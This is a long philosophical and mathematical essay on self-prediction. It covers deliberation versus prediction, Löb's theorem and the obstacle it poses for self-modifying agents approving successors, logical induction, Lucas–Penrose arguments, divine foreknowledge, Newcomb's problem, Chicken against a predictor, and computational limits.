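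Ganguly only sketches a proof, and the sketch has a serious gap. Ganguly asserts a connection with the halting problem but never shows how to turn a program into an environment in which the limit reveals whether the program halts. Ganguly also cites Gödel's theorem that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, but does not derive the claim from it. Finding the limit looks easier under Ganguly's own formula, because anyone who knows how fast the errors grow can calculate a time by which the predictions must have failed. The claim may still be true, though unproved, for environments where that rate is unknown.

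### Probabilities for one's own choices

The argument about F applies to forecasts that are certain to be right, so it does not settle whether Bob, while still deciding, can think it 70% likely that he will choose red.

Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Hájek quotes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and disagrees. Levi, the best-known defender of Spohn's side, holds in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do and predict it at the same time.

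One of their arguments assumes that a probability is a betting rate. If Bob thinks rain is 70% likely, he should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Suppose he is also offered a ticket that pays a dollar if he orders red wine, and he prefers white by only 5 cents' worth. He should buy the ticket at any price below 95 cents and then order red. The 95-cent limit reflects how little he cares about the wine rather than how likely he was to order red. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined this argument critically in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), and James Joyce objected in the same year that it relies on a faulty way of measuring belief. Joyce seems right, because Bob can have a degree of belief about what he will order even if offering him a bet would change it.

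Levi has another argument, which does not depend on bets. In Hájek's reconstruction, it goes roughly like this:

1. If Bob has probabilities for his own choices, he must be certain that he will choose rationally.
2. He is therefore certain that he will not choose any irrational option.
3. An option that he is certain he will not choose is not open to him.
4. So every option open to him is rational, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.
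5. But these principles do sometimes rule something out, so he cannot have such probabilities.

Hájek rejects several of these steps. A rational person need not be certain of being rational. Even if Bob is certain, he may not yet have worked out which option is the rational one, so he can't rule out the others. He can also be certain that he won't order a glass of petrol even though he is able to. Levi could assume that Bob sees at once which option is best, but Hájek answers that Bob would then have nothing to deliberate about. This reply is the most damaging, because deliberation takes time and Levi's argument works only for someone who needs no time to decide.

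Hájek also gives reasons for allowing these probabilities. Suppose he is choosing between job offers from two universities, and one raises its salary by $10,000. He would naturally think he is more likely to accept that offer than he was a minute ago, even if he is still undecided. Or suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he isn't allowed a probability for going to Iraq, he isn't allowed one for his wife being worried either.

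Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, take a middle position. They think gaps in a person's probabilities are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. Calling her 75% confident would now be misleading, but she has not yet reached a new figure. An airport arrivals board has a similar gap while its flaps are turning.

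Liu and Price also think that someone deciding whether to do something has no separate way to answer whether he will do it. Suppose the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While deciding, the guest can only think about whether to have toast, which answers both questions. Liu and Price accept that he could remember yesterday's estimate, or carry a phone that predicts his breakfasts. Whether that gives him a probability depends partly on what "probability" means and on whether the phone counts as part of him.

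The two sides agree on the main practical point. Joyce regards a half-formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, so he thinks people have such beliefs while deliberating. But he holds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Liu and Price conclude in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. It seems harmless for a program to store the number 0.7 next to "red", whatever the number is called, and what the program then does with it matters much more.

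*Prediction and Decision* (2026) goes further, arguing that we may conclude that we will do something directly from our reasons for doing it, without evidence that we are likely to, until we turn out to be wrong. That last condition matters in Liu and Price's story, where the guest keeps saying that he will order toast tomorrow and then doesn't. After a week of this, the owner has better grounds than the guest for predicting whether the guest will order toast.

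### The five-and-ten problem

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a way in which self-knowledge can go wrong in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code, and it chooses by looking for proofs:

```
Agent():
    search for proofs, up to some length, of statements of the form
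        "if Agent() takes the $5, it gets x dollars, and
         if Agent() takes the $10, it gets y dollars"
    if a proof turns up in which x is more than y:
        take the $5
    otherwise:
        take the $10
```

This program takes the $5, even though it looks sensible. Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose that the agent finds a proof of P. It then takes the $5.
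2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because logicians count any "if" statement as true when its "if" clause is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if the agent can prove P, then P is true. The agent knows its own code, so it can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

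(Because the agent searches only up to some length, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the limit must be generous.)

The agent makes no logical mistake, and P is true, but only because the agent does not take the $10. This makes P useless as a guide to action. The agent needed to know what it would have got by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant do not think anyone has a satisfactory general account of such questions for an agent that can work out what it will do.

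This particular agent can be repaired by making it first search for a proof that it will not take some option, and take that option if it finds one. The agent knows the payoffs, so it can prove that taking the $10 would get it $10. If it could also prove P, it could prove that it will not take the $10, since it can't get both $10 and nothing. But it would then take the $10, and its axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms prove only truths and this first search goes far enough, the agent never finds a proof of P.

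The repair is safe only if the agent's axioms are sound. An agent with inconsistent axioms could prove that it will not do something terrible, and then do it. A designer would therefore want the agent to check its axioms first.

### What a system cannot prove about itself

Kurt Gödel showed that the agent can't do this by itself. His second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any system of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

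Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. If a system can prove □P → P, where □P means "P is provable in the system", then it can prove P. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P ("if L is provable, then P").

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then the system can prove □L → P, because that is what L states. It can also prove □L, because it can check any proof that it has found. So it can prove P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
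2. We assumed that it can prove □P → P. Together with step 1, this proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L. The system has therefore proved L, and so it can prove □L.
4. From □L and □L → P, it proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". A system is consistent if 0 = 1 is not provable in it. If a system could prove its own consistency, it could also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because an "if" statement with a false "if" clause is true. By Löb's theorem it could then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

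By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "If I can prove Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. The same holds for any other statement, so a system can prove itself reliable only about statements it can prove anyway.

A proof of consistency from the system's own axioms would give little reason to trust the system in any case, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

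### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff derived a consequence for agents that build other agents or rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from its axioms that the action is safe. It wants to switch on a more capable successor with the same axioms and the same rule.

1. By its own rule, the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
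2. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that action safe.
3. It still has to get from "the axioms prove that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

The builder can't check all of its successor's possible actions in advance, because the successor may face situations the builder never thought of. The builder may therefore have to refuse to switch on a successor that is no more dangerous than itself. The same obstacle arises if the builder wants to approve its own future actions. At ten o'clock it acts on whatever its axioms prove, but it cannot prove then that doing the same at eleven will be safe.

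The builder can approve a successor with weaker axioms. If the builder has an extra axiom that everything provable from its other axioms is true, it can approve a successor that uses only those other axioms. That successor can approve only something weaker still. A designer who starts with ten such extra axioms, each covering the axioms below it, gets ten generations of agents, each able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described some technical ways to stop this decline, but none fully solved the problem.

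The obstacle is real for agents that insist on this kind of proof, but it is easy to exaggerate. It arises because the successor's actions depend on what the successor can prove. A builder could instead prove something about the successor's code directly, such as that it can never send a message without a human's approval. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries were of this direct kind, and Löb's theorem did not block them. Human engineers also replace old computers without first proving that arithmetic is consistent, and an agent willing to act on very strong evidence could do the same.

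### Trust without proof

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, presents a precise theory of such evidence about mathematics. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as it finds more proofs.

It works like a betting market. Each statement has a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the ticket's price is the statement's probability. The traders are simple programs that buy and sell according to patterns. One might buy tickets for every statement of a kind that has usually turned out to be true. Each day the algorithm consults more of these traders and sets prices at a fixed point where their trades have no expected profit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no trader whose strategy a fast program can carry out will make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

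Several kinds of self-trust follow from this:

- The algorithm becomes nearly certain that its axioms will not lead to a contradiction in any proof up to a given length. The length can grow far faster than the algorithm could ever check, for example to 2^(2^n) symbols on day n.
- It learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately.
- It trusts its later judgement. If it supposes that it will give a statement a probability above 90% after thinking for longer, it gives that statement at least about 90% now.

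The last of these resembles what Löb's theorem rules out for a system that relies on proof. Probabilities avoid the obstacle because they can be slightly wrong. For example, the algorithm's prices for statements like "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents" approach 50 cents, and the traders can't tell which side of 50 cents a price will fall on. Similarly, a reflective oracle settles on a 50% chance for a program that does the opposite of what it answers.

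By Gödel's theorem, consistent axioms still cannot prove the claim that no proof from them, of any length, ends in a contradiction. The algorithm's probability for that claim therefore settles at some value below 1.

These results hold only in the long run, and nobody can generally tell how long that is. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The theorem about later judgement covers only the algorithm's own future probabilities, so it gives no guarantee about a successor that reasons differently. Logical induction shows that a program can coherently trust its own reasoning, which was not obvious after Löb's theorem, but it does not provide the proof of safety that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent was looking for.

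### Whether human minds escape

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's work shows that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose defended a similar view in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Their basic argument is short:

1. Suppose that a program F can prove exactly the mathematical statements that a certain human mathematician can.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. In effect, G states that F cannot prove G, so if F is consistent, G is true.
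3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, and F does not match the mathematician after all.

The weak point is step 3. G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician needs to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to match the mathematician's own abilities, and people cannot prove that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960.

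Mathematicians' record would not support Lucas if he replied that they simply see that they are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms for arithmetic from what he took to be pure logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. F might also be so long and complicated that no mathematician could recognise it as a description of human reasoning, let alone see that it was consistent. In 1951 Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve.

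It is also easy to write a sentence that causes Lucas the same trouble that G causes F. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't show that the rest of us have a power of reasoning that Lucas lacked.

In his 1994 version of the argument, Penrose considers a mathematician who supposes "I am F", where F is a program, and who is certain that careful human mathematical reasoning is sound. Penrose derives a contradiction and blames the supposition that the mathematician is a program. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the certainty of being sound produces a contradiction by itself. Chalmers seems to be right, because the proof of Löb's theorem does not assume that the reasoner is a program. It assumes only that the reasoner can refer to its own proofs, check them and draw consequences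 from them. A mind that was not a program would face the same difficulty if it reasoned in this way and tried to prove itself sound.

Mathematicians trust the standard axioms anyway, because the axioms seem true and a century of work has turned up no contradiction in them. A program could trust them for the same reasons.

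## Foreknowledge of free choices

An agent that cannot predict its own decision may still be predictable to others. Since antiquity, philosophers have worried about a predictor that could never be wrong. If God has always known that Jones will mow his lawn on Saturday, it is hard to see how Jones could do anything else. Theological fatalism is the view that infallible foreknowledge would make every human action unfree.

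The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) points out that the argument about God's foreknowledge also applies to "Gud", an infallible being who exists in time and need not be divine in any other way.

### Pike's argument

Pike (1965), in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action*, held that Boethius had been right in the sixth century to see a conflict here but had not identified everything that produces it. Pike's argument goes roughly like this:

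1. Eighty years ago, God believed that Jones would mow his lawn this Saturday.
2. God cannot have a false belief.
3. If Jones can refrain from mowing, then he can make God's belief false, or bring it about that God never had that belief, or bring it about that God did not exist eighty years ago.
4. He cannot make the belief false, because of step 2.
5. He cannot do either of the other two things, because they concern the past, and nobody can now do anything about the past.
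6. So Jones cannot refrain from mowing.

If people act freely only when they could have done otherwise, Jones does not mow his lawn freely.

Pike's argument relies on God's belief being in the past, where Jones cannot affect it, and on the impossibility of that belief being wrong. It does not assume that the belief causes Jones to do anything. It also avoids the mistake of a cruder argument, which starts from the necessary truth that if anyone knows that Jones will mow, then he will mow, and wrongly concludes that he has to.

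### A God outside time

Boethius himself would have denied step 1. He thought that God is outside time and sees all of history at once, so God did not believe anything eighty years ago. Aquinas compared God to the centre of a circle, which is related in the same way to every point on the circumference.

One objection is that Jones has no more control over a timeless realm than over the past, so a similar argument could start from what God timelessly knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this version weaker, because people have firm intuitions about the past and hardly any about timelessness. Peter van Inwagen raised a more awkward problem. A timeless God could still cause a stone slab to exist now, inscribed with the prediction that van Inwagen will answer the phone at nine o'clock on a certain morning in 2034. If the inscription cannot be wrong, Pike's argument can start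 from the existence of the inscribed slab.

Swinburne's *In Defence of Open Theism* (2017) objects that a timeless God could not act in the world, because whatever directly causes an event must be acting when the event happens. Rogers's *Saving Eternity (and Divine Foreknowledge and Free Will)* (2022) defends an appeal to eternity against the philosopher William Hasker, but assumes a particular theory of time. Boethius's reply may succeed for a God who never tells anyone what will happen, but it fails for Gud and any other predictor that has its beliefs at particular times.

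### Past facts that depend on the future

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham denied step 5. He thought that some facts about the past are partly about the future, and that these are not yet fixed. In Swinburne's example, John meets Mary in 1988 and marries her in 1990. In 1989, he can still affect whether he met his future wife in 1988, by not marrying Mary. Philosophers call a fact like this "soft", whereas the fact that John met Mary is "hard" because nothing he does later affects it.

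Followers of Ockham say that God's belief about Jones is a soft fact. Jones cannot replace one past with another, but he can refrain from mowing, and if he were going to refrain, God would have believed something else all along.

But a belief seems as much a part of the past as an explosion last week. When John declines to marry Mary, their earlier meeting stays the same and only its description changes. If God's belief were like that, the same state of God's mind would count as the belief that Jones will mow, or as some other belief, depending on what Jones does eighty years later. John Martin Fischer finds this implausible, and he seems right, at least for any mind whose beliefs are anything like ours.

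Some philosophers reply that the order of explanation matters here, not the order of time. God believes that Jones will mow because Jones will mow, not the other way round, so the belief is no obstacle to Jones's freedom. Patrick Todd tests this reply with a case in which God foresaw an action you have not yet taken and punished you for it yesterday. The punishment depends on the action just as the belief did, but it is very hard to believe that you still have any choice about having been punished.

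Swinburne argues that an infallible belief about an undetermined act could exist only if the act caused the belief, and that no cause can come later than its effect. He reasons that until an event has happened, a strong enough agent could still prevent it, so it cannot already have caused anything earlier. This argument is not decisive, because someone who accepts backward causation can reply that an agent could prevent the event but will not, and that if the agent were going to prevent it, the earlier effect would never have occurred.

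### What people would freely do

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. With this kind of knowledge, Brutus could keep Caesar from crossing the Rubicon by offering him a bribe he knew Caesar would accept. Molina called it "middle" knowledge because it comes between God's knowledge of necessary truths and God's knowledge of what God has decided to create. In his account, God can combine the three to work out the whole of history without observing it.

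Middle knowledge explains how God could foresee free choices, but its effect on Pike's argument is less clear. According to Freddoso (1993), in *Review of God, Time, and Knowledge by William Hasker*, a follower of Molina should accept that God's belief is fixed and deny step 3. On this view, Jones can have the power to refrain without having any power over the past. It is only true that if he had been going to refrain, God would have known it.

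Hasker holds that having the first power entails having the second. He compares such cases to that of Thomas, who wants to marry Edwina but cannot because she is already married. Freddoso answers that Thomas can still lie to get a licence, appear before an official and recite the vows. The law stops these acts from counting as a marriage. But if Peter is foreseen not to watch a basketball game, nothing comparable stops him from turning on the television, or stops that from counting as watching.

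Freddoso is right that foreknowledge doesn't interfere with the television, but Pike never suggested that it did. Freddoso also agrees with Pike that there is no possible world in which Peter watches the game and God has always believed that he won't. They disagree about whether Peter's physical abilities are enough for freedom when a fixed fact about the past rules out his using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that middle knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for escaping the argument.

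Middle knowledge also faces the grounding objection. If nobody ever offers Caesar the bribe, nothing seems to make it true that he would freely have accepted it. His choice cannot make it true, since he never makes one. His character and circumstances cannot either, because on the libertarian view they leave the choice open. Nor can a decision of God's, because God would then be choosing for him.

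William Lane Craig answers in *Hasker on Divine Knowledge* (1992) that such truths are grounded in states of affairs that belong to the actual world "logically prior to its full instantiation". In other words, it is already a fact about our world that Caesar would accept, before one takes into account which people and choices it contains. A critic may feel that this locates the grounding facts without explaining them. Alvin Plantinga was more confident that some statements about what people would freely do are true than that every truth needs something to ground it.

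Ordinary speech gives Plantinga's view some support. People say "She would have helped if you had asked", and they are often right. But they usually say it because they know her character, which may support only the claim that she would very probably have helped. Molina's account requires a definite answer even when her character makes her equally likely to help or refuse.

Robert Adams also objected that if the truth about Caesar comes before Caesar in the order of explanation, and is inconsistent with his refusing the bribe, then something prior to his choice has already ruled out his refusing. Molina's theory would then take away the freedom it was meant to protect.

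### Denying that anyone could know

Open theists deny step 1. They think God is in time and has no infallible beliefs about what people will freely do. Some follow Aristotle's discussion of whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and hold that there is no truth yet for God to know. Others think there is a truth but that nobody could know it infallibly in advance.

Swinburne therefore restricts omniscience to what it is logically possible to know, much as most theologians restrict omnipotence to what it is logically possible to do. This limit is the same for every knower, so it avoids the problem with restricting omniscience to what a being of the relevant kind could know, which made a stone omniscient. Swinburne also applies the limit to God's own decisions. God must often have to choose between equally good actions, and would not be free to choose if God already knew infallibly which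 one God would take.

Open theism avoids Pike's argument completely by giving up foreknowledge of free choices, and its drawbacks are mostly religious. Freddoso lists Augustine, Aquinas, Luther, Calvin and many others who never considered giving up foreknowledge. Open theists hold that God knows present tendencies thoroughly enough to be almost sure of the future, and is powerful enough to put things right if someone does something unexpected, which Freddoso calls "damage control".

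One can also accept steps 1 to 6 and still call Jones free. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be morally responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. In a typical example inspired by his paper, a neurosurgeon called Black wants Mary to kill Smith and has secretly put a device in her brain. If she were about to decide against the murder, the device would make her decide to commit it. She decides on her own to kill Smith, so the device does nothing. It seems she could not have decided otherwise, yet most people would still blame her. David Hunt, who finds a similar idea in Augustine, thinks foreknowledge is a cleaner example still, because even if God's belief means that Jones cannot refrain from mowing, it plays no part in why he mows.

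This may be the best reply for someone who thinks freedom depends on where an action comes from. Many libertarians think it depends on having more than one option, and they will not accept the reply. It also does not explain how anyone could come to have the infallible belief.

### Three kinds of choice

How much a predictor could know about a choice depends on the kind of choice, and people call at least three kinds "free".

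Suppose that Alice turns down a job because it would take her away from her children, and that the earlier state of the world determines this choice by way of her reasons. Compatibilists call it free. Foreknowledge of it is coherent, since a mind that knew the laws of nature and the state of the world well enough could deduce it. Compatibilists have little to fear from Pike either. When they say that Alice could have taken the job, they mean roughly that she would have taken it if she had wanted to. (If somebody tells her the prediction, she may of course change her mind to spite them.)

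Now suppose that Alice is undecided and resolves to take the job if a radioactive atom decays within a minute, which has a 70% chance of happening, and to decline it otherwise. If this chance is irreducible, as most physicists think, nothing in the present state of the world settles what will happen, and the best forecast anyone can derive from it is 70%. Over many such cases, a predictor that has to name one outcome should always say that she will take the job, and it will be wrong about 30% of the time, however intelligent it is. Few people would call the atom's behaviour Alice's free choice, though her decision to rely on it may have been free.

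In a libertarian free choice, Alice would settle the matter herself, for her own reasons, and her choice would be neither determined nor accidental. Critics doubt that such a choice is possible, because if Alice could have chosen differently with exactly the same reasons, character and thoughts, the difference between the two outcomes looks like luck. Libertarians answer that she would have had a good reason for either choice, and that she would have brought it about herself rather than by luck.

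By definition, nobody could deduce a libertarian choice from the prior state of the world. Infallible foreknowledge of it would need some other source, such as direct sight of the future or middle knowledge, and the replies to Pike are in effect a dispute over whether any such source is possible. Todd argues in *Foreknowledge requires determinism* that Pike's argument is good evidence that no such source is possible. On his view, the causes that must be in place for anyone to have foreknowledge make Jones unfree, rather than the belief itself. This is persuasive for any predictor that has to learn about the world by physical means. Whether it applies to God depends on how God knows things, and there is little evidence about that.

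### Predictors that could be wrong

Most foreknowledge, unlike God's, rests on beliefs that could have been false. A student who reads the university's calendar may know when classes begin, even though a flood could have delayed them. Step 4 of Pike's argument fails for such beliefs. If a neighbour has predicted that Jones will mow his lawn on Saturday, Jones can make the prediction false by staying indoors. He cannot change the fact that the neighbour made the prediction, but that fact does not logically guarantee that he will mow.

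Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves a predictor of this sort. Alice sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that one, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

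| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. The average payoffs are then:

- closed box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

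On these figures, Alice should take only the closed box. This would be true even with a much less accurate predictor, because taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

But the money is already either in the closed box or not, and in both columns of the table Alice gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Defenders of taking both say the averages above are calculated as if her choice could affect what the predictor did yesterday, when it is only evidence about it. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so tend to end up richer. Decision theorists have never agreed on which choice is right.

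Both sides can agree that Alice is able to take one box or both. The two cells in which the predictor is wrong are real possibilities, and about one person in a hundred ends up in them. Raising the accuracy to 99.9999% would make these cells rarer without removing them, and would raise the average payoff for taking only one box to $999,999. Pike's argument applies only when an error is impossible. If the predictor does so well because Alice's brain determines what she will do, that determinism may threaten her freedom, but it would do so equally if nobody had predicted anything.

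### States that nobody can copy

In his 2013 essay on how well an outside observer could predict a human brain, Aaronson also suggested how such prediction might fail. Ordinary quantum randomness did not seem enough to him. A radioactive atom is unpredictable, but physicists can state its chance of decaying exactly, and something that follows fixed odds does not look much freer than something that follows fixed laws. He was interested instead in "Knightian" uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can justify even a probability.

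The suggestion depends on the no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an arbitrary unknown quantum state by any physical process. Measuring such a state generally disturbs it and reveals only partial information about it. Suppose some photons have been travelling since the early universe in quantum states that nothing has measured. If one of them hits Alice's brain and affects whether a neuron fires, the effect might grow until it changes her decision. A predictor would need to know the photon's state beforehand, but could not copy it or measure it without disturbing it. The laws of physics also give no probabilities for the state, which goes back to the initial conditions of the universe. Aaronson called these hypothetical states "freebits".

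Aaronson presented this as speculation, and there are several reasons to doubt it, the most obvious of which is biological. Brains are warm and noisy, and nobody has shown that a neuron's firing depends on details this small in a way that affects people's decisions. Aaronson's idea doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer, only to amplify small effects, but even if it does amplify them, their influence on Alice's decisions might be negligible.

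Another problem is that a forecaster who knows nothing about the incoming photons can still treat all their possible states as equally likely and calculate odds from that. If these odds kept matching what people did, there would be little reason to say that probabilities fail to capture their behaviour. Good calibration would not refute Aaronson by itself, because Foster and Vohra's randomising forecaster can achieve it against any sequence. But then it is hard to say what observation would distinguish freebits from ordinary chance.

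Unpredictability is also not enough for freedom. The same photons affect the weather, which nobody thinks has free will. Aaronson accepts this and treats unpredictability as at most a necessary condition for freedom. A compatibilist would deny that it is even necessary. And no-cloning limits only predictors that have to learn about photons physically, so it doesn't apply to a God who knows their states without measuring them.

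### What foreknowledge is good for

Suppose someone infallibly foresees that a bridge will collapse on Tuesday. This knowledge cannot help anyone save the bridge, because if someone saved it, it would not collapse, and nobody would have foreseen that it would. Hasker (2024) writes in *Et Tu, Zimmerman* that for someone who sees the whole future, it is "always already too late" to change any of it.

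Hasker concludes that what theologians call simple foreknowledge would be useless to God. This is knowledge of what will actually happen, with no middle knowledge of what would have happened otherwise. Hasker (2009), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, gives the argument in three steps:

1. If God bases a decision on foreknowledge, the decision must come after the foreknowledge in the order of explanation.
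2. If God's foreknowledge includes that decision, the decision must come before the foreknowledge in the order of explanation.
3. So if God's foreknowledge includes all God's decisions, God cannot base any of them on it.

Hunt (2009), in *Contra Hasker*, replies with an analogy. John must be born before anyone he fathers and after anyone whose son he is. He can still be both a father and a son, because his child and his parent are different people. Likewise, God can base a decision on foreknowledge of one thing while also having foreknowledge of the decision.

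Hunt's example is a game of rock-paper-scissors between God and Satan. God silently picks first, Satan then freely announces a choice, and God reveals the pick. If God foresees that Satan will say "scissors", God picks rock and wins. A God without foreknowledge might lose. As with a sealed prediction, the game works because Satan's choice does not depend on God's secret pick.

Hasker also argues that God would have nothing left to decide, since God already knows what God will pick. Hunt answers that this knowledge is not God's reason for picking rock, and that God can ignore it, much as a man deciding whether to visit Prague can ignore the fact that his keys are in his left pocket. This is a version of the dispute over whether one can predict a choice while still making it. Even someone who sides with Hasker on this point should admit that God wins the game.

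The example shows that foreknowledge can help someone respond to an event that the response does not affect. It does not show that God can avert anything, because Satan still says "scissors". Hunt, Hasker and Dean Zimmerman all accept some version of the condition that a decision cannot depend on a belief if the belief depends on a future event that itself depends on the decision.

Hasker thinks that almost nothing meets the condition in practice. In May 1940, German troops encircled a British and French force at Dunkirk, and calm, foggy weather helped most of it escape by sea. Some people thought God had arranged the weather. But if God did this after foreseeing the encirclement, the weather in the days beforehand would have affected the troops' movements, and so the encirclement that God foresaw. Hunt suggested that God might instead have spoiled the German air force's sausages. Hasker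 replies that rotting sausages give off gas and heat, some of which would reach the battlefield, and that small disturbances can grow without limit. He also holds that an event with even a slightly different causal history would have been a different event.

This seems too strict. God needed to foresee only that the army would be trapped, not the position of every molecule around Dunkirk, and the army would presumably have been trapped whatever the sausages smelled like. But to know that the encirclement did not depend on the sausages, God would have to know what would have happened without them, and simple foreknowledge does not include that.

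To prevent a disaster, one needs a conditional forecast, such as "The bridge will collapse unless somebody repairs it". An engineer can often supply one, and a repair does not prove the engineer wrong. When free choices are involved, infallible conditional forecasts would require middle knowledge, with all its difficulties, but fallible ones require only some knowledge of the people involved. A good but fallible conditional forecast may therefore be more useful for preventing a disaster than foreknowledge of what will actually happen.

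### Losing at Chicken

Foreknowledge can even be a handicap. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The table below uses payoffs from a Stanford page, with a person playing against a predictor. The person's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
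| Person drives straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Brams (1983), in *Superior Beings*, uses game theory to ask how an omniscient being would fare against ordinary people. Suppose that in the game of Chicken, the predictor always knows what the person will do and chooses the best response, and the person knows this. If the person swerves, the predictor will drive straight, and the person gets 1. If the person drives straight, the predictor will swerve to avoid a crash, and the person gets 3. The person therefore drives straight, and the predictor gets 1.

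Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* recommends the game to anyone who has to play against an omniscient alien with a planet at stake. The player must truly intend not to swerve. A player who plans to bluff and swerve at the last moment will lose, because the predictor foresees the swerve. The player must also know about the predictor's ability. Someone who took the predictor for an ordinary driver might reasonably swerve, so the predictor has reason to hide its ability.

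Few games have this feature. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams considers the 78 essentially different games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. The predictor's known omniscience gives the other player the best outcome at the predictor's expense in only six of them, including Chicken. In two more, the predictor also does worse than its opponent, and both miss an outcome they would have preferred. In other games, omniscience can help. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) considers players who each try to do what is best for the others and thereby make everyone worse off, and finds that an omniscient player could not make this mistake.

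Brams's solution is to let the players take turns changing their moves after their first choices, while thinking several moves ahead. If both swerve, neither then has reason to change. This may suit a diplomatic crisis that goes on for weeks, but it does not help if the first choices lead to a crash, because the drivers can no longer change their moves.

A commenter on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that if there is a God, he does not play Chicken. A predictor that had to play could do better by committing first. If it visibly threw its steering wheel out of the window before the person had decided what to do, the person would do best to swerve, and the predictor would win 3 to 1. However, an ordinary driver could win the same way without foreseeing anything.

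## Tasks that are possible but cost too much computation

A program has to work out its answers step by step, and even a computable problem may take more steps than any real machine will ever complete. This matters to any agent that doesn't have unlimited time. In a few cases, mathematicians have proved that no method avoids the long calculation. More often they only believe it, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems showed that several of these beliefs were false.

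### More time solves more problems

Computer scientists describe how much computation a method needs by how its number of steps grows with n, the length of the input. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It takes exponential time if the number grows like 2^n. For n = 300, n³ is 27 million and 2^n is about 2 × 10^90.

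Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. In its modern form, it states that if g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), then some yes-or-no problem is solvable in about g(n) steps but not in f(n) steps. (Both must be ordinary functions that a program can easily compute.) To see why some problem is solvable in about n³ steps but not in n², consider this program:

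```
Deadline(p):
    let n be the length of the text p
    run p on its own text until n³ steps have passed
    if p has answered "yes":
        answer "no"
    otherwise:
        answer "yes"
```

1. Deadline always finishes, in about n³ steps.
2. Suppose that another program, q, always gives the same answers as Deadline but takes at most n² steps.
3. Imitating one step of q may cost Deadline several steps. But we can add blank spaces to the end of q's text, which makes n larger without changing what q does. With enough of them, n³ steps are plenty for Deadline to finish running q.
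4. Deadline then gives the opposite answer to q, so the two do not always agree after all.
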